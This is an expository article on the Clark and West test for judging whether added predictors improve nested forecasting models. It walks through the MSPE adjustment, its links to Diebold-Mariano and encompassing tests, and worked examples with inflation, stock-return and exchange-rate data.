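# The Clark and West Test: Judging Whether Added Predictors Improve a Forecast

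## Comparing forecasts from a small model and a larger one

Economists use the Clark and West test, a statistical test for comparing forecasts, to judge whether one or more predictors added to a simple forecasting model carry information about the future. Todd Clark, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and Kenneth West, of the University of Wisconsin, first developed it for the case where the simple model is a random walk. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) extended it to simple models in general. The test is needed because a larger model has more coefficients to estimate, and errors in those estimates make its forecasts worse, so a plain comparison of forecast errors tends to favour the simple model.

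Inflation is a typical application. The usual starting point is an autoregression, a model that forecasts a series only from its own past values. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) counts autoregressions among the best methods that rely only on historical data, and notes that recent work on UK inflation has struggled to outperform one that uses only two past values.

Medina Magro and Saiz, in *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy*, build an index of how the press writes about prices. They subtract the number of articles that point to falling inflation from the number that point to rising inflation, and divide the result by the number of relevant articles. Does adding such an index to the autoregression improve the forecasts?

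Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Pulse*, put the question to US data. They had language models classify *Wall Street Journal* articles from January 2000 to April 2025 by whether each one pointed to higher or lower inflationary pressure, and they turned the answers into an index. Then they compared two equations, which in simplified notation are

$$\pi_{t+1} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \pi_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

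$$\pi_{t+1} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \pi_t + \gamma_2 s_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the year-on-year change in consumer prices in month $t$ and $s_t$ is a three-month average of the index. The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) at five horizons.

| Months ahead | Autoregression | With news index | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
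| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −9.6% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −11.5% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −12.0% |
| 12 | 1.27 | 1.30 | +3.1% |
| 24 | 1.51 | 1.98 | +31.4% |

The index seems to improve forecasts up to six months ahead and worsen them beyond that. Part of the worsening probably comes from the method, which forecasts distant months by applying a one-month equation repeatedly. When Kwon and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each horizon, the two models were equally accurate at twelve months and nearly so at twenty-four. They report no significance tests for these differences, so a reader cannot tell from the table which are due to chance.

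### Splitting the data

Fit to past data cannot show whether an added predictor improves forecasts. Least squares, the standard way of choosing coefficients, minimizes the sum of squared errors in the estimation data, so adding a predictor can never worsen the fit there, even if the predictor is random noise. Forecasters therefore hold some data back. They estimate each model on the first $R$ observations, forecast the next one, compare the forecast with the outcome, then move forward a period and repeat until they have $P$ forecasts. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, use the customary name for this, a "pseudo-out-of-sample" exercise. It is "pseudo" because the researcher already has the later data but makes each forecast without using it.

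There are three schemes for estimating the coefficients as the forecasts move forward in time: recursive, rolling and fixed. With $R = 120$ months, all three forecast month 121 from months 1 to 120. For month 122, the recursive scheme adds the new month and re-estimates the model on months 1 to 121, so its sample keeps growing. The rolling scheme also drops the oldest month and uses months 2 to 121, which keeps the window at 120. The fixed scheme applies the coefficients from months 1 to 120 throughout. The recursive estimates become more precise as data accumulate, while the rolling estimates stay about as imprecise as they were at the start.

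Choosing where to split the sample is largely a matter of judgment. A larger $P$ provides more forecasts for judging accuracy but leaves fewer observations for the first estimates. Clark and McCracken found ratios of $P$ to $R$ from 0.05 to 10 in published work, with equal splits fairly common. They found little guidance on which ratio is best. Kwon and colleagues used the recursive scheme and began with half their sample, so $R$ and $P$ were each roughly 150 months. Some researchers compare forecasts over two or more periods to see whether a predictor remains useful. In earlier work, Clark and McCracken evaluated one set of forecasts over 1977–1989 and another over 1990–2003.

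### Measuring the errors

Call the smaller model, without the added predictors, the benchmark or model 1, and the larger one model 2. If $\hat y_{i,t+1}$ is the forecast of $y_{t+1}$ that model $i$ gives at date $t$, the model's mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is

$$\text{MSPE}_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{R+P-1}\left(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{i,t+1}\right)^2 .$$

Squaring the errors penalizes one large error more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Other penalties are possible, such as the absolute error, but the Clark and West test uses squared errors.

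An MSPE means little without knowing how variable the series is, so researchers usually report the two models' errors relative to each other. The out-of-sample R-squared is

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSPE}_2}{\text{MSPE}_1}.$$

(The $R$ here is unrelated to the number of estimation observations.) Cabrera (2021), in *Predictive Regression Forecasts*, gives the formula for stock returns and credits it to Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). A value of 0.05 means that the larger model's MSPE is 5 percent lower than the benchmark's. Unlike the R-squared of an ordinary regression with a constant, the out-of-sample R-squared can be negative, which happens whenever the larger model forecasts worse than the benchmark. In the news-index example, the 9.6 percent cut in root mean squared error at one month corresponds to an out-of-sample R-squared of about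 0.18, and the 3.1 percent increase at twelve months corresponds to about −0.06.

Other papers report the ratio of the two MSPEs without subtracting it from one. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports this ratio for inflation autoregressions with and without the Chicago Fed's index of national economic activity. In that paper, a ratio below one is equivalent to a positive out-of-sample R-squared.

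### Nested models

Two models are nested when setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. The two inflation equations above are nested because the second becomes the first when $\gamma_2 = 0$. An inflation forecast from a survey of economists and one from bond prices are not nested, since neither is a special case of the other.

Clark and West single out two settings where nested comparisons come up constantly. In finance, the benchmark is often the proposition that a stock's expected return never changes, so that the best forecast is a constant mean. The larger model keeps the constant and adds a predictor, classically the dividend-price ratio (dividends paid over the past year, divided by the share price):

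$$r_{t+1} = \beta_0 + e_{t+1} \qquad \text{against} \qquad r_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(D/P)_t + e_{t+1}.$$

In macroeconomics, the benchmark is an autoregression and the larger model adds past values of another variable. A model of inflation might add the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full capacity. In an example from Clark and McCracken, the benchmark forecasts the change in core inflation from its last two values, and the larger model adds the Chicago Fed index.

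In each of these comparisons, the question is whether the extra coefficients are zero. If $\beta_1$ or $\gamma_2$ is zero, the predictor has no population predictive content, meaning it would not improve the forecasts even if the forecaster knew every coefficient exactly.

### Testing the difference

One of two forecasts will nearly always have the lower MSPE in a given stretch of data. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of survey forecasts of inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80 and forecasts from inflation-indexed bonds with 1.92. The survey's error is lower, but this could happen by luck even if the two sources were equally accurate in the long run.

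The standard tool for this problem is the test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from the difference in squared errors at each date,

$$d_{t} = \left(y_{t}-\hat y_{1,t}\right)^2-\left(y_{t}-\hat y_{2,t}\right)^2,$$

which is positive in periods when the second forecast was closer. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test puts on trial, is that $d_t$ has an expected value of zero, so that the two forecasts are equally accurate. The Diebold-Mariano statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

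$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d)}.$$

If the null is true, this statistic follows the standard normal distribution in large samples, provided that $d_t$ has a stable mean, stable correlations over time and a finite, positive variance. The calculation does not require the forecasts to come from a statistical model. The statistic is the t-statistic from a regression of $d_t$ on a constant.

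The rejection rule depends on the alternative hypothesis. A two-sided test rejects when the statistic is far from zero in either direction (beyond 1.96 at the 5 percent level). This suits cases where neither forecast has a special status, and *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the two-sided test because it needs no benchmark. A one-sided test rejects only when the second forecast is sufficiently better, with a cut-off of 1.645 at the 5 percent level and 1.282 at the 10 percent level. Studies of nested models generally use the one-sided test because the researcher wants to know whether the added predictors help.

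Statisticians judge a test by its size, which is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power, which is how often it rejects a false one. A test run at the 10 percent level should have a size of 10 percent. If it rejects a true null only 2 percent of the time, it is undersized, or conservative. A test that rarely rejects produces few false alarms, but it also misses real effects.

The standard error needs care when the forecasts look more than one period ahead. Consider forecasts of the change in prices over the coming twelve months, one made in January and the next in February. If oil prices jump unexpectedly in April, both forecasts miss, and so do the ones made in March and in the months before January whose windows include April. Successive errors therefore resemble one another, and forecasts made $h$ periods ahead have errors that stay correlated for up to $h-1$ periods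 even when the model is right. A hundred such forecasts contain much less evidence than a hundred separate ones. The ordinary standard error ignores this and typically comes out too small, which produces too many rejections. An autocorrelation-consistent standard error corrects for it by adding in the covariances between nearby dates:

$$\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\hat\gamma_j\right)},$$

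where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of $d_t$, $\hat\gamma_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ periods earlier, and the weights $w_j$ shrink as $j$ grows. For one-step forecasts, Clark and West consider the ordinary standard error good enough.

### Why the test misleads when models are nested

The Diebold-Mariano test is poorly suited to comparing the two inflation equations when the null is true and the news index is useless.

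Its true coefficient is then zero, but nobody knows that, and least squares applied to 120 months of data will return some other number because of chance correlations. Say it returns 0.1, and leave the remaining coefficients the same in both models. In a month when the index stands at 2, the larger model's forecast is 0.2 percentage points away from the benchmark's, for no good reason. If the benchmark's error that month is $e$, the larger model's squared error is

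$$(e-0.2)^2 = e^2 - 0.4e + 0.04 .$$

The middle term averages close to zero over many months, because a useless index doesn't help predict whether the benchmark forecast will be too high or too low. The 0.04 remains because it is positive whether the estimated coefficient is above or below zero, so estimating a coefficient that is really zero can only add to the expected error. More useless predictors increase this added error, and a longer estimation sample reduces it.

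When the added predictors are worthless, the larger model should forecast less accurately, and $\bar d$ should be negative. But the Diebold-Mariano test compares its statistic with a normal distribution centred on zero. A one-sided test of this kind therefore rejects a true null far less often than its stated level. It also has little power, because a useful predictor must first offset the error from estimating its coefficient. With the true coefficients, the two models' forecasts would be identical under the null, so $d_t$ would be zero at every date and have no variance. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) calls this variance degeneracy, and it also removes the usual justification for the normal distribution. Diebold has since objected to using the test to compare models at all.

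The ordinary test is biased against the larger model, so a rejection in that model's favour is still useful evidence. In a forum thread on Estima's *DMARIANO*, a software procedure for the test, Todd Clark writes that the conventional version is conservative at short horizons, and that a rejection is a good sign that the larger model is more accurate.

A failure to reject is much harder to interpret. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's 2008 article, shows that a variable is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period even when it does predict returns with a stable coefficient. Clark and West's stock-market example has the same ambiguity. They forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 in excess of the interest rate from 1964 to 2004, starting from 120 months of data. Under the rolling scheme, the constant-mean benchmark had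 an MSPE of 18.92 and the model with the dividend-price ratio 19.57, an out-of-sample R-squared of about −0.03. Under the recursive scheme, the figures were 18.91 and 19.14, or about −0.01. An investor would have had smaller squared errors on average with the constant, but dividends may still carry information about returns. To test for this, Clark and West estimate how much of the larger model's MSPE is noise from estimating the extra coefficient and subtract that amount before comparing the models.

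## How the Clark and West adjustment works

In the inflation example, estimation error moved the larger model's forecast 0.2 percentage points away from the benchmark's, which added 0.04 to its expected squared error. A forecaster cannot know that the true coefficient is zero, but can calculate the 0.04 by squaring the gap between the two forecasts. Clark and West average this squared gap over all the forecast dates and subtract the average from the larger model's MSPE.

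### Splitting the difference in squared errors

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the forecasts of an outcome $y$ from the benchmark and the larger model, with errors $e_1 = y - f_1$ and $e_2 = y - f_2$. The larger model's error equals the benchmark's error plus the gap between the forecasts, $e_2 = e_1 + (f_1 - f_2)$. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(f_1-f_2) - (f_1-f_2)^2 .$$

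The left side is the difference used in the Diebold-Mariano test. Its average over the forecast dates is the benchmark's MSPE minus the larger model's.

Suppose the added predictors are worthless. The products $e_1(f_1-f_2)$ should then average close to zero, like the middle term in the inflation example. (Their expected value is exactly zero if the benchmark always forecasts no change and the outcome really is unpredictable. When the benchmark has coefficients of its own to estimate, Clark and West treat zero as an approximation.)

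The other term, $-(f_1-f_2)^2$, is never positive, so it pulls the average difference below zero under the null hypothesis, however many forecasts the researcher collects.

In *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, Clark and West (2004) calculate the size of this effect for a very simple case. The outcome is unpredictable with a mean of zero, the benchmark always forecasts zero, and the larger model forecasts the average of the last $R$ observations. The expected squared gap between the two forecasts is then the variance of the outcome divided by $R$. The benchmark's MSPE should be about 10 percent lower than the larger model's when $R = 10$, and about 1 percent lower when $R = 100$.

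They also checked the argument on artificial data in which the predictor had no connection to the outcome. With 120 observations for estimation and 144 forecasts, the larger model had the higher MSPE in 90.3 percent of the simulations. After they added the squared gap back, the average difference across simulations was within 0.0002 of zero, for an outcome with a variance of 1. The median difference was still slightly below zero, but a longer tail of large positive values offset this in the average.

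### The statistic and the rejection rule

The adjustment term is the average squared gap between the forecasts. In practice, the easiest way to run the test is to build the adjusted difference date by date:

$$c_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (f_{1,t}-f_{2,t})^2\right].$$

The average of $c_t$ is the benchmark's MSPE minus the larger model's adjusted MSPE. A researcher regresses $c_t$ on a constant, with no other variables, and the t-statistic on that constant is the Clark-West statistic:

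$$CW = \frac{\bar c}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar c)} .$$

This is the Diebold-Mariano calculation with $c_t$ in place of $d_t$, and the same advice on standard errors applies. The calculation uses only the outcomes and the two sets of forecasts, so anyone who has saved those can run it without re-estimating either model.

Useful predictors raise the statistic, so Clark and West use the one-sided cut-offs of 1.282 (10 percent level) and 1.645 (5 percent level). These cut-offs come from the normal distribution. The statistic does not follow that distribution exactly in most applications, but Clark and West argue that the test's false rejection rate is only slightly below the stated level.

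### A worked example

The table shows an example over eight periods, in which the benchmark always forecasts zero and the larger model's forecasts alternate between 1 and −1.

| Period | Outcome | Larger model's forecast | $e_1^2$ | $e_2^2$ | $(f_1-f_2)^2$ | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
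| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 1.625 | 1.875 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The larger model has the higher MSPE, 1.875 against 1.625, so the raw difference is −0.25. Adding the adjustment term of 1 gives an adjusted difference of +0.75. Its standard error is about 0.92, so the Clark-West statistic is about 0.81. This is well short of the critical value of 1.282, and eight forecasts are too few to reject the null hypothesis here.

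If the evaluation lasts 32 periods and the same pattern occurs four times, the averages don't change, but the standard error falls to about 0.44. The Clark-West statistic rises to about 1.71, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. The out-of-sample R-squared is still $1 - 1.875/1.625$, or about −15 percent, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic is −0.57.

The larger model forecasts considerably worse than a constant zero, yet the test indicates that its predictors carry information. Both are true because the forecasts tend to have the right sign but are too large. The sign was right in four of the seven periods in which the outcome moved, including both large moves. When it was wrong, though, a forecast of 1 or −1 added substantially to the squared error. Halving every forecast would have lowered the MSPE to 1.5, below the benchmark's 1.625.

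With a zero benchmark, the adjusted difference at each date is $2yf_2$, so multiplying every forecast by the same positive number multiplies the average and its standard error by that number and leaves the Clark-West statistic unchanged. Halving the forecasts to 10 and −10 would have produced an MSPE of about 94 and the same statistic of 1.71. A high statistic is therefore no evidence that the forecasts were accurate as issued.

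### The same statistic as an encompassing test

Adding the squared gap back cancels the second term of the decomposition, which leaves only $-2e_1(f_1-f_2)$. Since $f_1 - f_2 = e_2 - e_1$, the average adjusted difference is

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{P}\sum e_1(e_1-e_2).$$

Pincheira Brown (2022), in *A Power Booster Factor for Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, gives the algebra line by line. The sum measures whether the benchmark's errors move together with the gap between the two forecasts. If the benchmark tends to forecast too low in the months when the larger model's forecast is higher, the larger model contains predictive information that the benchmark lacks.

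Economists had used this quantity before, to test for forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another when the best weighted average of the two puts no weight on the other. To see the connection, give the larger model a weight of $w$ and the benchmark $1-w$. If $A$ is the adjustment term, the MSPE of the combined forecast is

$$\text{MSPE}(w) = \text{MSPE}_1 - w\,\bar c + w^2 A .$$

When $w$ is small, the $w^2$ term hardly matters, so a little weight on the larger model lowers the MSPE whenever $\bar c$ is positive. The best weight is $\bar c/(2A)$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the larger model on its own, which beats the benchmark only if $\bar c$ exceeds $A$, that is, if the best weight is above one half. In the worked example the best weight is 0.375, so giving the larger model some weight would have lowered the MSPE, but a forecaster using only one of the two models would have done better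 with the benchmark.

According to *Go Wild for a While!* (2021), which proposes a modified version of the test, a rejection indicates that combining the two forecasts should be better than using either one alone. In *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, however, the best weight on the larger model is exactly one whenever the added predictors are useful. Estimation error explains the difference. A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have no reason to mix in the benchmark, since the larger model already contains it. When the coefficients are estimated, mixing in the benchmark shrinks the noise along with the signal, and the best weight is usually below one. A forecaster also has to choose the weight in advance, whereas the 0.375 is calculated from past outcomes.

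Clark and West acknowledge the link to encompassing but prefer to describe their procedure as a comparison of MSPEs, corrected for the larger model's bias. In a 2005 version of the paper, they say they focus on the MSPE because applied researchers care about it. A researcher could instead check other implications of the null hypothesis. Chong and Hendry's encompassing test uses the average product of the benchmark's error and the larger model's forecast, and a test by Chao, Corradi and Swanson uses the average product of that error and each added predictor. If the predictors are worthless, all of these averages should be near zero. Unlike these alternatives, Clark and West's choice connects directly to the expected difference between the two MSPEs.

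### Why the adjusted difference overstates the gain

The adjusted difference is twice the improvement in accuracy that the larger model would deliver without estimation error.

To see why, suppose that the forecaster knows all the coefficients. Let $g = f_2 - f_1$ be what the added predictors contribute to the forecast. The benchmark's error is then $e_1 = e_2 + g$. The larger model has already used everything in $g$, so its own error $e_2$ is uncorrelated with $g$, and

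$$E[e_1^2] = E[e_2^2] + E[g^2].$$

The true reduction in MSPE is therefore $E[g^2]$. The adjusted difference, however, has an expected value of

$$2E[e_1 g] = 2E[(e_2+g)g] = 2E[g^2].$$

According to Clark and West, the contribution comes only from the part of the added predictors that the benchmark's predictors cannot reproduce. A news index that only repeated last month's inflation would contribute nothing to an autoregression, however well it tracked inflation on its own.

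Suppose the larger model's forecasts contain no estimation noise, and its MSPE is 0.95 while the benchmark's is 1, a gain of 5 percent. The squared gap between the two forecasts also averages 0.05. Subtracting it gives the larger model an adjusted MSPE of 0.90 and an apparent gain of 10 percent. Because there was no noise to remove, the subtraction removed part of the model's real forecast error.

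In real applications the gap between the forecasts contains both signal and noise. Let $Q$ be the reduction in MSPE with known coefficients and $N$ the extra error from estimating them. The expected values are easy to find when the benchmark is zero and the estimation errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the predictors at the forecast date:

| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adjustment term | $Q + N$ |
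| Raw difference in MSPE | $Q - N$ |
| Adjusted difference in MSPE | $2Q$ |

The raw difference measures finite-sample accuracy, so it is positive on average only if the predictors' contribution, $Q$, exceeds the error from estimating their coefficients, $N$. The adjusted difference is positive on average whenever $Q$ is positive, because it measures population predictive content. When $Q$ is positive but smaller than $N$, the larger model should forecast worse than the benchmark, but a long enough evaluation should still produce a significant Clark-West statistic. If the eight-period averages in the worked example were the true expected values, $Q$ would be 0.375 and $N$ 0.625.

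The doubling does not affect the test, because the standard error doubles too, but it does affect any result reported in units of forecast error. Pincheira Brown, for instance, divides the adjusted difference by the benchmark's MSPE and treats the result as the sample version of the percentage difference between the two MSPEs. That works for the paper's purpose, which is to build a factor that rises above one when the larger model is right, but as an estimate of how much the added predictors could improve the forecasts, it would be about twice as high as it should be. The out-of-sample R-squared should come from the unadjusted MSPEs. To estimate the gain if the coefficients were known, a researcher should halve the adjusted difference.

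Clark and West apply the test to forecasts of monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate against four currencies. The benchmark forecasts no change. The larger model, re-estimated each month on the last 120 months of data, uses a constant and the difference between the two countries' interest rates. The Canadian and Japanese forecasts cover January 1990 to October 2003, and the Swiss and British ones start in January 1985.

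| Country | Benchmark MSPE | Larger model's MSPE | Adjustment term | Raw difference | Adjusted difference | Clark-West statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.36 | 2.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.78 |
| Japan | 11.32 | 11.55 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| Switzerland | 12.27 | 12.33 | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| United Kingdom | 9.73 | 10.16 | 0.44 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The interest-rate model beat the benchmark only for Canada, yet the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level for both Canada and Switzerland. Halving the Swiss adjusted difference gives an estimate of 0.45 for $Q$, which leaves 0.51 for $N$. On these figures, interest rates carried some information about the franc, but estimating the coefficients added slightly more error than that information removed. The adjustment does not make every model look useful. For Britain, it raises the difference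 only to roughly zero, as one would expect from a useless predictor.

To check whether a rejection in favour of a model with the higher MSPE was due to chance, Clark and West simulated data in which the predictor mattered, with values chosen to resemble their exchange rates. With 120 months for estimation and 240 forecasts, the benchmark had the lower MSPE in about 47 percent of the simulations and the test rejected at the 10 percent level in about 61 percent, so both happened in at least 8 percent. With 1,200 forecasts, the figures were about 33 and 98 percent, an overlap of at least 31 percent. The extra forecasts made the predictor much easier to detect, but each forecast still relied on coefficients estimated from only 120 months of data.

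### When the benchmark forecast is zero

For exchange rates and some other asset prices, the natural benchmark is that nobody can predict the change. In statistical terms, the changes form a martingale difference sequence, one whose next value has an expected value of zero given everything known so far. The forecast $f_1$ is then always zero, the benchmark's error is the outcome itself, and the average adjusted difference reduces to

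$$\bar c = \frac{2}{P}\sum y f_2 .$$

The test now depends only on the average of outcome times forecast, $yf_2$. If $y$ is an asset's return in excess of the interest rate, $yf_2$ is the profit each period of a trader who buys $f_2$ dollars' worth of the asset when the forecast is positive and sells short $|f_2|$ dollars' worth when it is negative. The adjusted difference is twice the average profit. With the ordinary standard error, the Clark-West statistic is the strategy's Sharpe ratio (the average profit divided by the standard deviation of the per-period profits) times the square root of the number of periods. In the worked example, the trader makes 2, 1, −1, −1, 1, 2, −1 and 0, an average of 0.375 per period.

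In their 2004 draft, Clark and West derive the product of outcome and forecast but do not mention trading. They describe their question about MSPEs as "isomorphic" to one about encompassing. Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, started from trading instead and constructed a test whose statistic they interpret as the normalized return of a trading strategy. Pincheira, Hardy and Bentancor (2022), in *A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark*, simplified that test by avoiding a term that should be zero when returns are unpredictable but can be sizable in practice.

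Thinking in terms of profits helps explain why the out-of-sample R-squared is so often negative for asset prices. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R^2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026) compares the best possible forecasts with a random walk, assuming that the chance of getting the direction right does not depend on the size of the move. The R-squared then depends on the square of the forecaster's edge over a coin toss. If returns follow a normal distribution, being right 55 percent of the time allows an R-squared of only about 0.6 percent. By the one-over-$R$ rule above, estimating even one coefficient from 120 observations lowers the R-squared by about 0.8 percentage points. A forecaster with a real edge could therefore expect a negative R-squared and still make a positive average profit before costs.

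Unlike a real trader, the trader in this story pays no trading costs and takes larger positions when the forecasts are larger, so a few large forecasts can dominate the average. For currencies, the change in the exchange rate is also only part of a real trader's return, because the trader earns interest on one currency and pays it on the other.

The average profit can also be positive without good timing. Stocks have tended to return more than the interest rate, so a model that forecast the same positive return every month would make money in most long samples. The test could reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone if the benchmark forecast were zero. Studies of stock returns usually avoid this by using the historical average return as the benchmark. The adjusted difference is then twice the average of $(y-f_1)(f_2-f_1)$, so the imaginary trader buys only when the larger model forecasts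 an above-average return, and gains from buying only if the return exceeds the average.

*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* uses a similar idea to judge stock-market predictors without first turning them into forecasts. The method subtracts a predictor's historical average from its current value and sizes a market position by the difference. In simulations, the average alpha of these positions (their return beyond what exposure to the market would explain) was zero when market returns were unpredictable. It was positive when they were predictable, even though the out-of-sample R-squared remained negative.

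## Which hypothesis is tested, and when a one-sided alternative is right

The interest-rate model for the Swiss franc had a higher MSPE than the no-change benchmark, yet the Clark-West test rejected the null hypothesis in favour of the model. The two results are compatible because the null hypothesis concerns the true coefficients on the added predictors, while the MSPEs come from forecasts made with estimated coefficients. Economists disagree about whether a forecast comparison should test the true coefficients or the accuracy of the forecasts, and the choice determines whether a one-sided test makes sense.

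### The null and the alternative

Clark and West compare two linear models, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$y = X_1'\beta + u_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = X_1'\delta + Z'\gamma + u_2 .$$

$X_1$ holds the benchmark's predictors, including the constant, and $Z$ holds the added ones. The coefficients are population values, the ones that minimize the expected squared error. A forecaster could learn them exactly only from unlimited data. The errors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what remains at those values, so unlike $e_1$ and $e_2$ they contain no estimation error. The hypotheses are

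$$H_0: \gamma = 0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \gamma \neq 0 .$$

If the null is true, the larger model reduces to the benchmark, so $u_1$ equals $u_2$ at every date and the two models have the same expected squared error.

With several added predictors, the null is that all their coefficients are zero, so a rejection does not identify which predictor matters. The null also concerns only linear relationships. Suppose inflation tends to be higher when news coverage is extreme in either direction, and the news index is symmetric around zero. The best linear coefficient on the index could then be zero even though the square of the index would help forecast inflation. A researcher who suspects this has to add the square as a predictor.

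### Why added predictors cannot hurt in population

The larger model can always copy the benchmark by setting the coefficients on $Z$ to zero. Its best coefficients must therefore do at least as well:

$$\min_{a,\,b} E\left(y - X_1'a - Z'b\right)^2 \;\le\; \min_{a} E\left(y - X_1'a\right)^2 .$$

This rules out a loss of accuracy. The gain is the earlier $Q$, the average square of what the added predictors contribute to the forecast. That contribution is $\tilde Z'\gamma$, where $\tilde Z$ is the part of $Z$ that the benchmark's predictors cannot reproduce linearly, so

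$$E[u_1^2] - E[u_2^2] = \gamma' V \gamma, \qquad V = E[\tilde Z \tilde Z'] .$$

With one added predictor, the right-hand side is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $\tilde Z$. The gain is zero if $\gamma$ is zero and positive otherwise, unless one of the added predictors duplicates the others. Equal accuracy in population and $\gamma = 0$ are therefore the same hypothesis, and if it is false, the added predictors must improve accuracy in population.

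The one-sided alternative is that the added predictor improves forecast accuracy, and its coefficient $\gamma$ can have either sign. Because $\gamma$ is squared, a news index that predicts lower inflation is as useful as one that predicts higher inflation by the same amount, and either raises the expected Clark-West statistic.

Half of a two-sided test's false rejections would come from negative statistics, which cannot reflect a larger model that truly forecasts worse in population. In the exchange-rate results, the statistics for Canada (1.78) and Switzerland (1.88) are significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

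### Reading a large negative statistic

A negative Diebold-Mariano statistic is common in nested comparisons because estimation error alone can produce it. In *Clark-McCracken test*, a thread on the Estima software forum, a user compared 14 quarterly forecasts from a benchmark with those from a larger model that had four extra coefficients. The benchmark's MSPE was 26.9 and the larger model's was 43.3, and the user asked whether the benchmark was significantly better. Todd Clark replied that the tests reject only in favour of the larger model. He explained that if the benchmark is the true model, it should also forecast better in a finite sample, and the forecaster should use it.

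Clark's further claim that a failure to reject implies that the smaller model is the true one is too strong, especially with 14 forecasts. In this example, the encompassing t-statistic, which is the Clark-West statistic under another name, was 0.69, below the 10 percent critical value of 1.19. That result is compatible with useless predictors, but also with useful ones whose coefficients the user had estimated badly. Another output in the thread had a raw t-statistic of −0.23 but an encompassing statistic of 3.11, well above its 1 percent critical value of 2.20.

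A Clark-West statistic of −2 or −3 is more unusual. It means that the outcome tended to fall below the benchmark's forecast when the larger model's forecast was above it. Estimation error does not systematically produce this pattern, because it is as likely to push a forecast in the right direction as in the wrong one.

One possible cause is a relationship that changed sign. Suppose the benchmark forecasts zero and the coefficient on a predictor $x$ was $b$ in the estimation data but $-b$ afterwards. The larger model forecasts $bx$ when it should forecast $-bx$, and the expected adjusted difference is $-2b^2E[x^2]$. The predictor would still be useful to someone who knew the new coefficient. Chance or a coding error, such as a reversed sign or misaligned dates, could also be the cause. The researcher should report that the test did not reject, then check the data and whether the coefficient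 changed over time. Switching to a two-sided test after seeing the negative result would raise the false rejection rate.

### When a two-sided test is needed

The proof requires that the larger model can reproduce the benchmark, and that both models' coefficients minimize the loss that the researcher uses to evaluate the forecasts. Without these conditions, either forecast may be better.

A model that forecasts inflation from the output gap and one that uses a news index instead are non-nested, so either could be more accurate even with known coefficients. The Clark-West adjustment is also inappropriate for them. A researcher could treat either forecast as the benchmark, and the two adjusted differences would be $2e_1(e_1-e_2)$ and $2e_2(e_2-e_1)$. They add up to $2(e_1-e_2)^2$, which is never negative. If the two forecasts have independent errors with mean zero and a variance of 1, they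 are equally accurate, but each adjusted difference has an expected value of 2. With enough forecasts, the test would find each model significantly better than the other. It would do so because each contains information the other lacks, so an average of the two would be more accurate than either. Clark and West also warn that the usual standard errors for this statistic can be seriously misleading when models are non-nested.

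The same caution applies when two researchers each add a predictor to the same autoregression. Each can use the Clark-West test to compare their larger model with the autoregression, but a statistic of 2.5 for one and 1.8 for the other does not establish that the first model forecasts better. Ranking the two models requires a two-sided test that compares their forecasts directly.

Two learners (procedures that turn data into a forecasting rule) may also use the same predictors. For example, least squares and ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, can converge on the same forecasts as data accumulate. Neither then has more population content, but one may have much less estimation error. Either could have the advantage, depending on the data, so the test should be two-sided.

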